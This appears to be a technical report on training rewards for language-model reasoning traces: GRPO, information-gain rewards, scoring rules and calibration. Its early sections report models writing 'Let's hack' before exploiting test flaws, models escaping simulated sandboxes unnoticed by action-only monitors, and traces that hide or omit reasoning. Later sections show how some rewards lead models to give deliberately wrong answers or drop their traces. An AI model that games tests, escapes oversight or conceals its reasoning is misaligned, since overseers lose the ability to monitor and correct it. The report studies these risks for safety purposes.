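# Rewarding truthful reasoning traces in language models: information gain, scoring rules and peer prediction

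## Reasoning traces and the ways in which they can be good

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its answer. It may be three lines of arithmetic for a school word problem, or it can run to thousands of words of attempts, checks and fresh starts for a hard competition problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that people can usually, but not always, read the traces of today's models.

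Reasoning traces matter because models answer hard questions better when they write first, and because the people who oversee models read traces to find out what the models are doing. Some training methods therefore reward the trace itself, and one family of them rewards it according to how much it helps someone predict the right answer. A trace could earn this reward by stating what the model has good grounds to believe, but it could also earn it by dropping a hint. Statisticians and economists have faced the same problem with people, and have worked for decades on how to pay them for information so that they earn the most by telling the truth.

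### How training shapes a trace

The first reasoning traces came from users prompting a model to think step by step, which improved its answers. Developers of reasoning models now use reinforcement learning to train them to write at length before answering. The model produces an output, a program assigns it a number (the reward), and an update to the model makes outputs with high rewards more likely.

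The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with a reward that had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces also changed in ways that nobody had specified. They grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the word "wait" suddenly became frequent, and some traces mixed English and Chinese. Because rewarding correct answers had not made the traces easy to read, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language when it trained the later model R1. This made the traces more readable but the model slightly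 worse at its tasks.

R1-Zero learned through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a whole group of outputs, sixteen in R1-Zero's case. Each output *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ, and the algorithm turns the rewards into advantages:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

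The update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. A cap limits how much any one update can gain from changing an output's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference version of the model. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of the sixteen outputs are correct, each correct output has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses, only an output's reward relative to the other outputs for the same prompt matters. Adding the same amount to all sixteen rewards therefore has no effect, and the model learns nothing from a group in which every output earns the same reward.

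In the basic version of GRPO, every token inherits the advantage of the output it belongs to. A false step in a trace that ends at the right answer therefore gets as much encouragement as the sound steps around it. (*DeepSeekMath* also reports a version with a separate score for each step, which did better.)

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, conclude that researchers should stop treating the tokens in a reasoning trace as thoughts. They argue that training rewards the answer without guaranteeing that the trace is correct, and that a model that writes "aha" has had no sudden change of internal state that the word could express. Their criticism concerns the raw text, which they distinguish from the tidied summaries that some companies show to users. They accept that the raw text helps the model, but object to what people infer from it. Their argument is a good reason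 not to assume that a trace explains an answer, but it doesn't show that traces are useless as evidence.

### What overseers get from traces

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which overseers can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, whether it is doing what they intended. The monitor is often a second language model that reviews an agent's actions along with its trace. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading the trace can work far better than watching actions and outputs alone. For example, models have written "Let's hack" in their traces before exploiting a flaw in a test.

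That example comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which gives two reasons why traces might be informative. The first is necessity. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token, so for a long enough sequence of dependent steps it has to use the trace as working memory, writing out intermediate results and reading them back. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to. Necessity is the stronger reason because a tendency can change, but even necessity ensures only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, and the incriminating part may be missing.

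Both grounds weakened during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* still described models' poor control over their traces as reassuring. On December 2, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that monitorability depends on were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), said that some were weakening "faster than we anticipated".

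The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), relayed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the test had reached about 6 minutes at most. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* independently put the model's limit at probably 15 to 40 minutes on a wider set of tasks. The same team's median forecast, from data up to April 2026, had been that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. At least for GPT-6 Astra, the argument from necessity no longer holds for tasks below its estimated limit.

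Propensity also looks less reliable. Recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of a trace when testers tell them to, but they still can't do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models do this unprompted. OpenAI likewise says in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade, and that it has seen no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text. The causes don't look temporary. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links reasoning without a trace to better base models, and control over the trace to reinforcement learning and model-written training data. It forecasts that models will become harder to monitor through their traces.

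Monitoring only a model's actions is not a safe alternative. AISI also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) under a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and it comes from a pre-release version without safeguards, so it measures ability more than inclination. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

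Rewarding the trace adds another pressure. Korbak and colleagues warn that supervising traces directly might make them reflect a model's decisions less faithfully, though they allow that it could also make models reason more safely. The effect presumably depends on which quality is rewarded, and a trace can be good in several ways that are easy to confuse.

### Five properties of a trace

Three roles recur in this report. The writer is the model that produces the trace and earns the reward. The reader is the model whose prediction is measured with and without the trace, and it is often the same network as the writer. The target is what the reader has to predict, such as the reference answer, the next word of a text, or another model's report.

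A trace has true content if its statements are true and its steps valid. It is honest if it states what the writer believes. A model's belief in a statement is the probability it assigns to that statement. A trace is faithful if it reports what actually led the writer to its answer. It is sufficient for a reader if the reader can work out the answer from the trace alone, and predictively useful if the reader gives the target a higher probability with the trace than without it. Unlike the first three properties, sufficiency and usefulness depend on the reader, so the same trace can have them for one reader and not for another.

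Suppose a model is asked whether 391 is prime, and the prompt happens to contain an answer key. The model copies "not prime" from the key, while its trace gives the factorization 17 × 23 = 391. The trace is true, and the model believes every statement in it. But the factorization played no part in the answer, and an overseer looking for cheating would learn nothing from the trace. Some people would call it dishonest to leave out the key, but treating the omission as a failure of faithfulness distinguishes it from stating something the model doesn't believe.

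Another writer says that the digits of 391 add up to 12 and concludes that 3 divides the number. The sum is 13, which the same writer gives correctly when asked separately, and deleting the trace doesn't change its verdict on 391. A careless reader still becomes more confident that 391 is not prime, which is right, but a reader that checks the sum may not become more confident at all. Such cases also occur in real experiments. Kambhampati and colleagues survey some in which traces on the way to a solution fail tests of logical validity.

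A third writer tries 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, finds that none of them divides 391, stops too early and concludes that the number is prime. This trace is honest and faithful but mistaken. It makes a reader worse at predicting the correct answer and better at predicting the writer's, so its value depends heavily on which answer is the target. AISI's tests may have produced real examples. Models that acknowledged what the testers defined as cheating often described it as allowed, which AISI says was potentially out of genuine misunderstanding.

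The last writer believes that 391 is not prime and produces the single line "The answer is: not prime."

| Trace | True | Honest | Faithful | Sufficient | Useful for predicting the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorization, with the answer copied from a key | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Wrong digit sum | no | no | no | for a careless reader | for a careless reader |
| Search that stops at 13 | no | yes | yes | yes, for the writer's answer | no |
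| Bare announcement | yes | yes | no, it gives no cause | only by copying | yes |

A reward for usefulness alone would rank the only faithful trace in the table last, because it is the one that hurts the reader. This is a coincidence of the cases chosen, since a competent writer that reports its real reasoning will usually help the reader.

In real training, too, a trace can have one of these properties and lack another. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measure two of them, faithfulness and sufficiency. To measure faithfulness, they cut a trace short at every token, force the model to answer, and compare the probability of its final answer with the probability under the full trace. A score near zero means that the answer did not depend on the trace. This captures only part of faithfulness, because a trace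 can affect an answer without describing how the model reached it. To measure sufficiency, they delete the answer from the trace and ask a second model to solve the problem from what remains, once with the question and once without. If the two results agree, they count the trace as sufficient, though they call this test permissive.

They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 puzzle-like tasks with rewards for correct answers only. Training improved accuracy, but dependence on the trace fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. In a matrix puzzle, for example, the traces shrank to vague plans while the answers got better. On tasks where both scores ended low, a model trained to answer directly, without a trace, did about as well. A small model could often solve the 40 tasks without writing out its reasoning, so the result may not carry over to problems that require long reasoning.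 It does show that rewarding correct answers alone does not guarantee traces worth reading.

### A yes/no question with even odds

A small example is enough to show the arithmetic behind rewarding information. A question has the answer yes or no, each equally likely in advance. The writer has private evidence that points to the correct answer 80% of the time. The reader doesn't have this evidence and has to predict the answer.

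Bayesian updating revises a probability in light of evidence by multiplying the prior odds by how much more likely the evidence is under one answer than under the other. Evidence for "yes" is four times as likely when the answer is yes (80%) as when it is no (20%), so even odds become four to one, a probability of 80%. A reader that learns which way the evidence points, and knows how reliable it is, gets the same probability.

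The log-probability of an event is the logarithm of its probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is 0 for a certainty and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. When a reader moves from 50% to 80% on the correct answer, the log-probability of that answer rises from −0.693 to −0.223, a gain of 0.470 nats. An information-gain reward is given for this kind of rise. One time in five, the evidence misleads the reader, who then has only 20% on the correct answer and loses 0.916 nats. On average, the reader gains 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916, or about 0.193 nats.

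That average is also a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much log-probability a forecaster loses on average by using one distribution when another is correct. Here the forecaster is a reader who stays at 50/50 when the correct probabilities are 80/20. GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model is an estimate of a KL divergence too.

Mutual information is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Between the writer's evidence and the correct answer it is again 0.193 nats, out of the 0.693 nats (one bit) needed to settle the question. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) rewards traces for their mutual information with the model's own output. Mutual information does not depend on what the words mean. If the writer always wrote "no" when the evidence favored "yes", and "yes" when it favored "no", a reader that knew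 this would still gain 0.193 nats.

In an equilibrium, no participant can gain by changing only its own strategy. Suppose the writer is rewarded by however much its text improves the reader's prediction, and the reader tries to predict well. Honest reports with a reader that trusts them form an equilibrium, and so do reversed reports with a reader that reverses them back. In a third, uninformative equilibrium, the writer's text is unrelated to its evidence and the reader ignores it, so the reader's prediction stays at 50%.

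## Rewards that pay a trace for improving a prediction

An information-gain reward scores a trace by how much it raises the log-probability that a reader gives the target. Write *x* for the question or the preceding text, *c* for the trace and *y* for the target. The reader gives the target the probability *q*(*y* | *x*) before it sees the trace, and *q*(*y* | *x*, *c*) afterwards. The trace earns

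*r*(*c*) = log *q*(*y* | *x*, *c*) − log *q*(*y* | *x*)

In the yes/no question, the reward for an honest trace is therefore 0.470 nats when the writer's evidence is right and −0.916 nats when it misleads. The wording of the trace affects the reward only by changing the reader's prediction.

This reward needs no answer checker, which is useful because a program can check a number but can't easily check a proof or a paragraph of history. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so the reward works wherever the training data contain a target. The reward can also differ between two traces that both end in wrong answers, because the reader may assign the right answer a higher probability after one than after the other.

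### What the reward measures on average

The cross-entropy CE(*p*, *q*) is the average of −log *q*(*y*) when the target follows the distribution *p* and the forecaster uses *q*. It is low when the forecaster gives high probabilities to what actually happens. Averaging the reward for a fixed trace over the correct distribution *p* gives

average *r*(*c*) = CE(*p*, *q* without the trace) − CE(*p*, *q* with the trace)

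A trace's average reward is therefore the amount by which it reduces the reader's cross-entropy. When the writer's evidence points to "yes", the correct probabilities are 80/20. A trace that moves the reader from 50/50 to 80/20 then reduces cross-entropy from 0.693 to 0.500 nats, which is the 0.193-nat difference found earlier.

To connect this with mutual information, average over the possible traces too. Let *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) be the correct probability of the target for someone who has seen the trace and knows how the writer chooses its words. A reader that updates by Bayes' rule from correct starting probabilities uses exactly this number, so its average reward is the average of log *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*). That is the definition of the mutual information between trace and target, given *x*. Real readers make mistakes, and in general

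average reward = mutual information + reader's error without the trace − reader's error with it

where each error is the KL divergence from the correct probabilities to the reader's. Suppose the reader trusts the writer too much and jumps to 95% when the evidence justifies only 80%. Its error with the trace is 0.140 nats, so the average reward falls from 0.193 to 0.053. At 99% the average reward is negative, although the writer has reported the same evidence just as honestly.

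The formula also shows that "information gain" is a loose name for the reward in most of the training methods below. In the yes/no question, the writer has evidence that the reader lacks. In these methods, the writer sees only the question or the preceding text, which the reader also sees, and writes its trace without looking at the target. The trace and the target are therefore statistically independent given *x*, and their mutual information given *x* is zero. The whole reward comes from the other two terms, which measure how much the trace corrects the reader's errors. For example, a model might give "391 is prime" a probability of 50% at first glance and almost zero after working out 17 × 23, although the question already determined the answer. The trace supplied computation, which would earn no reward if the reader were perfect. People who sell information usually have evidence that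 the buyer lacks, so theories about paying them don't automatically apply here.

### RLP: a thought before the next token

*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) applied the reward during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. The method needs no questions or reference answers, because the target is the next token of a document. One round of training goes as follows.

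1. The program takes a document and picks one position in it at random. In theory the reward could apply at every position, but writing thoughts for all of them would be very expensive.
2. The model reads the text up to that position and writes 16 separate traces, which the method calls thoughts, about what should come next.
3. The same model reads the text together with each thought in turn and gives the actual next token a log-probability.
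4. A baseline model reads the text without any thought and gives the same token a log-probability. Subtracting this number from each of the 16 others gives the rewards.
5. The algorithm compares the 16 rewards and makes the tokens of the better thoughts more probable. It treats the rewards as fixed numbers and updates the model only through the thought tokens, so it never trains the model directly on the next token.

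The baseline is a slowly moving average of the model's past versions. After each update, the new baseline consists of 99.9% of the old one and 0.1% of the current model. Hatamizadeh and colleagues give two reasons for the lag. A frozen baseline would grow too different from the model in training, which would make gains look easy. A baseline with no lag would push the reward towards zero and, they argue, encourage degenerate strategies. At the end of their shorter experiments, which lasted 200 updates, the starting model still made up about 82% of the average. A positive reward could therefore mean that the thought helped, or that the current model had become better at predicting than its earlier versions.

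The group comparison resembles GRPO's, but without the division by the standard deviation. The advantage of a thought is 16/15 times the difference between its reward and the group's mean, which equals its reward minus the average of the other fifteen. All sixteen rewards contain the same baseline term, which cancels, so the baseline has no effect on training in the algorithm as published. Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested four update speeds for the baseline and report that the one they chose worked best, with overall scores ranging from 38.82% to 39.54% across the four. If their code follows their formulas, those differences are just variation between runs.

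A thought that hurts the prediction can also become more probable, because the update compares thoughts only with each other and not with the option of not thinking. In a worked example from the paper, four thoughts receive rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30 nats, and the last has an advantage of +0.33 because it does the least harm. The authors correctly show that moving probability towards such a thought still raises the expected reward.

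On a set of mathematics and science benchmarks, RLP raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, from 30.32% to 36.03%. Continued ordinary pretraining on the same tokens raised it only to 30.85%. After both versions were trained further on worked solutions and on problems with checkable answers, the RLP version scored 42.51% and the other 39.90%. Because writing thoughts takes extra computation, the authors also compared the two methods with roughly equal computing budgets. Ordinary pretraining then used about 35 times as much text and scored 38.04%, against 43.36% for RLP.

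For a larger model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, the average score rose from 42.81% to 61.32%, although the score on AMC23, a set of competition problems, fell from 70.63% to 57.19%. After both versions received the same later training, the RLP version's lead over the ordinary one shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. Much of the initial gain may have been in skills that later training would have taught anyway.

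### Paying for a correct guess

Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), which Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) developed at Microsoft, also has a model think before predicting the next token. After its trace, the model makes one guess and gets a reward of 1 if the guess matches the text and 0 if it doesn't, so the average reward is the probability of a correct guess rather than its logarithm. If a thought raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 5%, the average reward rises by 0.04 under RPT and the reward rises by 1.61 nats under RLP. Most guesses on such tokens get no reward under RPT, so the model has to sample many guesses to learn which thoughts help.

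RPT also concentrates on difficult tokens, chosen by how uncertain a smaller model is about them. Dong and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter model already trained to reason. On the hardest tokens in a set of competition mathematics texts, the model predicted 20.43% correctly without thinking, but only 1.41% when it had to reason first. After RPT, it reached 23.75% with reasoning. The model evidently had to learn to think before predicting the next token, even though it could already reason about mathematics problems.

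Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared RLP with RPT on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. With equal amounts of text, RLP scored 43.35% and RPT 41.69%. With equal computation, the scores were 42.86% and 35.68%. This is decent evidence for RLP's logarithmic reward, although RLP's developers ran the comparison and tested only one small model.

### Rewards for the probability of a reference answer

Most related methods train the model after pretraining, on questions with reference answers. The model writes a trace, the program replaces the model's answer with the reference answer, and the model computes the probability of the reference answer given the trace. Again, the same network writes the trace and scores the answer. The methods differ mainly in how they turn the probabilities of the answer's tokens into a reward.

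The simplest reward is the probability of the whole answer, which is used in VeriFree, a method by Zhou and colleagues. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) explains that this equals the average reward from sampling an answer and giving a reward of 1 for an exact match, but without the randomness of sampling the answer. The product of token probabilities becomes tiny for long answers, so VeriFree drops questions with answers longer than seven tokens.

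*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the answer's token probabilities instead of multiplying them. If a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is 0.0063 and the average is 0.537. Raising the first probability to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the average only to 0.550. A single unexpected word, such as a synonym, therefore lowers the score less. RLPR then subtracts the answer's score without any reasoning and limits the result to between 0 and 1.

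Subtracting the no-reasoning score would not by itself change a group comparison, for the same reason that RLP's baseline cancels. The limit at zero does change it, because it gives every trace that does worse than no trace a reward of 0, so the algorithm no longer favors the least harmful of them. When Yu and colleagues removed both the subtraction and the limit, accuracy fell by 2.7 points on TheoremQA, a benchmark of university-level science questions, and by 2.4 on Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems. Replacing the average with the product lowered accuracy by more than 20 points on each. The full method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over seven benchmarks from 40.9% to 53.6%, compared with 52.6% for training with a rule-based answer checker and 49.4% for Yu and colleagues' reproduction of VeriFree.

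### The trace as a hidden variable

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, reach a logarithmic reward from another direction. They treat the trace as a latent variable, an unobserved step between the question and the answer. The quantity they want to raise is the log-probability of the reference answer averaged over all the traces that the model might write:

log (average over traces of *q*(*y* | *x*, *c*))

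Training could raise the logarithm of the average of *q*(*y* | *x*, *c*) over traces *c*, but the gradient of this quantity is hard to estimate from samples. By Jensen's inequality, the average of log *q*(*y* | *x*, *c*) is a lower bound on it, so training can raise that average instead. This method, JEPO, is named after the bound.

Suppose the model writes two traces equally often, and the reference answer has a probability of 90% after one and 10% after the other. The logarithm of the average probability is log 0.5, or −0.693, while the average of the logarithms is −1.204. The gap of 0.511 nats is the KL divergence from the model's distribution over traces to its posterior distribution, which reweights the same traces by how probable they make the reference answer. Here the posterior is 90/10 instead of 50/50. To close the gap, the model would have to write each trace as often as it would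 appear in a sample selected using the reference answer, and that selection does not depend on whether the trace is true.

Tang and colleagues tighten the bound by averaging the probabilities of several traces before taking the logarithm. Each trace's reward is the group's score minus the score of the other traces without it. In the example, the better trace's reward is log 0.5 − log 0.1, or 1.61 nats, and the worse trace's is −0.59. JEPO is also designed to improve the reader, by training the model directly to produce the reference answer after each trace. In RLP, the reader improves only as a side effect.

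On mathematics problems with short answers, JEPO did about as well as training with an answer checker. For proofs, where no checker was available, Tang and colleagues measured the probability that the trained models assigned to unseen reference proofs. JEPO did better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the reference text, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Much of the benefit came from the direct training on answers, since the 70-billion-parameter model did worse without it.

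### When the best trace is almost no trace

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared these rewards on two models of about 3 billion parameters. One reward was the log-probability of the reference answer given the trace. An information-gain reward would also subtract the answer's log-probability without a trace, but that term is the same for every trace in a group, so the two rewards rank the group's traces identically.

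On short mathematics answers, all the rewards led to similar accuracy when the model always chose its most probable next token. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, accuracy was 42.7% with the checker reward, 43.3% with the log-probability reward and 44.2% with the probability reward. When the model instead sampled its answers at random from its probabilities, accuracy was lower with the log-probability reward (34.7%) than with the other two (about 41%).

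The log-probability reward led clearly on perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the reference answer a higher probability. Perplexity was 2.2 after training with the log-probability, 7.1 with the probability and 13.9 with the checker. The probability reward did worse than the log-probability because rewarding the rise in probability itself favors overconfidence. In the yes/no question, moving the reader to the justified 80% gives an average reward of 0.18, but moving it to complete certainty gives 0.30. A logarithmic reward gives an infinite penalty for certainty in a wrong answer, so a model trained on it keeps some probability on other plausible answers.

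The rewards had different effects on long answers. The probability of reproducing a whole proof word for word is so small that the models learned almost nothing from the probability reward. They did learn something from the log-probability reward, but their traces nearly vanished. On a set of proofs, Qwen-2.5-3B's traces shrank from about 226 tokens to about 5, which is the length of the formatting alone. Its perplexity was then 2.77, the same as after supervised fine-tuning without any trace.

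Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that in the untrained models, longer traces went with lower log-probabilities for the reference answer, which would explain the initial push towards short ones. The traces later recovered their length on short mathematics answers, but not on proofs and general instructions. Penalizing short traces prevented this collapse but made results worse. They have no full explanation, but note that Tang and colleagues, who did see a benefit on proofs, trained for about ten times as long. The collapse is consistent with the reward, which gives a trace no credit for explaining the answer unless it improves the reader's prediction. This can leave an overseer with no trace to read.

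The table shows what each method scores. In all of these methods, the reader sees both the question and the trace, and the reward is for the complete trace. Other designs hide the question or give a reward at each step.

| Method | Target | Reader | Reward for a trace | Baseline without a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLP | next token of a text | current model | log-probability of the target, minus baseline | slowly updated copy of the model |
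| RPT | next token of a text | none, the writer makes a guess | 1 for a match, otherwise 0 | none |
| VeriFree | short reference answer | current model | probability of the whole answer | none |
| RLPR | reference answer | current model | average token probability, minus baseline, kept between 0 and 1 | score of the same answer without reasoning |
| JEPO | reference answer | current model | effect on the group's log-average probability | none |
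| Plain log-probability | reference answer | current model | log-probability of the whole answer | none |

### What the experiments measured about the traces

Developers judged these methods by the accuracy of answers or predictions, or by the probability of reference texts. These results are some evidence about the traces, since a model that writes its own traces and then solves new problems more often has probably learned to write something useful. But accuracy can rise for other reasons, as it did for the small model whose answers came to depend less on its traces during training on puzzles. Even a trace that clearly helps may contain statements that are false or that the writer doesn't believe.

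Yu and colleagues came closest to a test with human judges. They had people mark sampled responses as correct or incorrect, then checked whether the correct ones received higher rewards. On general questions, their probability score separated correct from incorrect responses better than a rule-based checker or a specially trained verifier model did. But people judged whether each response was correct, so a sound derivation and a lucky one with the same final answer would count the same. Yu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the reward and the length of a response, which rules out changing the length as a crude way to raise the reward.

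The other checks were less thorough. Dong and colleagues counted words and phrases typical of reasoning, such as "alternatively", in 200 responses from each of two models. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured the length of the traces. In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park (2026) compared a log-likelihood reward with a correct-or-incorrect reward on the same training data. The log-likelihood reward led to higher accuracy on general questions (36.4% against 34.6%) but made no real difference in mathematics and science. They then refined it to give more credit to trace tokens that become more probable when the answer is in the model's prompt. This raised accuracy further, but they acknowledge that it may favor tokens that merely reveal the answer.

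Hatamizadeh and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen thoughts and reported that they were grammatical and relevant to the context. They also argue that RLP can't reward empty confidence, because the target comes from real text and confidence in a wrong token lowers the reward. This is a good argument about the prediction, but the reward doesn't constrain the content of the thought. In their printed example, a news report about a school ornament competition breaks off at "The four winning classes will". In its thought, the model predicts that the next sentence will add a detail, such as what the winners receive, and ends with a note to keep the neutral news tone. The prediction may well be what the model believes. The note about tone is an instruction, so it can't be true or false, but it can still help the model predict the next word.

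## What proper scoring rules guarantee, and whose forecast is scored

Hatamizadeh and colleagues' argument that RLP can't reward empty confidence relies on a property of the logarithm that statisticians have known since the early 1950s. A forecaster whose reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome gets the highest reward, on average, by stating what it believes. When a model is trained on such a reward to write reasoning traces, the reward depends on the forecast of a reader who sees the trace. The writer only sends that reader a message, so the property doesn't guarantee that the trace will be honest.

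### Paying a forecaster for its belief

A scoring rule assigns a reward to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if a forecaster maximizes its expected reward, calculated from its own belief, by stating that belief. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected reward. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to meteorology, where Glenn Brier looked in 1950 for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

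Write *s*(*y*) for the probability that the forecaster states for the outcome *y*. The two best-known strictly proper rules are

logarithmic reward = log *s*(*y*)

Brier reward = −(*s* − *y*)²

In the Brier rule for yes/no questions, *s* is the stated probability of "yes", and *y* is 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no".

The proof for the logarithmic rule is short. Let *b*(*y*) be the forecaster's belief. By that belief, stating *s* instead of *b* costs the forecaster, on average,

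Σ *b*(*y*) log *b*(*y*) − Σ *b*(*y*) log *s*(*y*) = Σ *b*(*y*) log [*b*(*y*) / *s*(*y*)]

The right-hand side is the KL divergence from *b* to *s*. It can't be negative, because log *t* is never more than *t* − 1 and equals it only at *t* = 1. Putting *t* = *s*(*y*)/*b*(*y*) and averaging gives

Σ *b*(*y*) log [*s*(*y*) / *b*(*y*)] ≤ Σ *s*(*y*) − Σ *b*(*y*) = 0

So the average loss in score is at least zero, and it is zero only if the stated forecast matches the belief for every outcome. Under the Brier rule, the average loss is (*s* − *b*)². A forecaster who believes 80% and states 95% loses 0.140 nats on average under the logarithmic rule and 0.0225 under the Brier rule.

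Many natural rewards lack this property. Rewarding a forecast by the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred favors claims of certainty, as in the earlier comparison of rewards for reference answers. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that a rule that gives 1 whenever the outcome forecast as more likely occurs is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives forecasts of 51% and 99% the same score. Training on correct answers alone also leaves a model's stated confidence unconstrained.

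Waghmare and Ziegel also note that a proper scoring rule stays proper if it is multiplied by a positive constant or if an amount that depends only on the outcome is added to it. The baseline in an information-gain reward is such an amount, because the trace can't change it, so the reward is a strictly proper score. RLPR's reward isn't strictly proper, because it averages token probabilities and cuts off negative values.

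### RLCR: scoring a stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, applied a proper score to something that the model itself states. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty, and a confidence between 0 and 1. If *z* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

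*R* = *z* − (*s* − *z*)²

Adding the two terms might seem risky, because a model could give an answer that it knows to be wrong, state zero confidence and collect a perfect calibration score. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay. If the answer has a probability *b* of being correct, the average reward works out as

average *R* = *b*² − (*s* − *b*)²

For any answer, the best confidence to state is *b*, the probability that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then *b*², so the best answer is the one most likely to be correct.

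*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) gives another explanation, based on a user who acts on the answer only if the stated confidence reaches some threshold *t*. When the user acts, they gain 1 − *t* if the answer is right and lose *t* if it is wrong. The RLCR reward is twice this user's payoff, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Overstating confidence makes the user act at thresholds where acting loses on average, and understating it keeps the user from acting at thresholds where acting gains on average.

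The theorem does not extend to every proper score. If the logarithmic rule replaces Brier's, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, while a sincere answer earns less than 0 on average unless it has at least about a 65% chance of being correct. Damani and colleagues built a test in which the model saw at most five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. The model trained with the logarithmic version learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. It was perfectly calibrated but got no answers right, while the model trained with the Brier version got 34.4% right. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the model trained with the logarithmic version did not learn to do this, though it was slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than the Brier one.

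The weights matter too. If the Brier term is doubled, a model whose best available answer has less than an even chance of being right gets a higher expected reward by answering wrongly on purpose, while still stating its confidence honestly. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out which pairs of rewards for right and wrong answers rule this out, and report that models trained on pairs that don't sometimes give deliberately wrong answers on practical datasets.

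Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing one or both of the key paragraphs from two thirds of them so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone. The "other tasks" are datasets the model had not trained on.

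| Training data and test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, six other tasks | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, same task | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, five other tasks | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The stated confidence improved a great deal with little loss of accuracy, but the effect on the surrounding text is less clear. When the HotpotQA model had to state its confidence without first writing an analysis, ECE rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, so most of the improvement did not depend on the analysis. Damani and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was correct. Small classifiers did better with text from the RLCR model, including its analysis, than with text from the correctness-only model, but a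 classifier with 7 billion parameters did about equally well with either. In mathematics, the analyses stayed generic and often had no connection to particular steps of the solution. RLCR rewards the stated confidence directly, but rewards the analysis only through its effect on that confidence and the answer. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model states within its reasoning.

### From the theorem to a trained model

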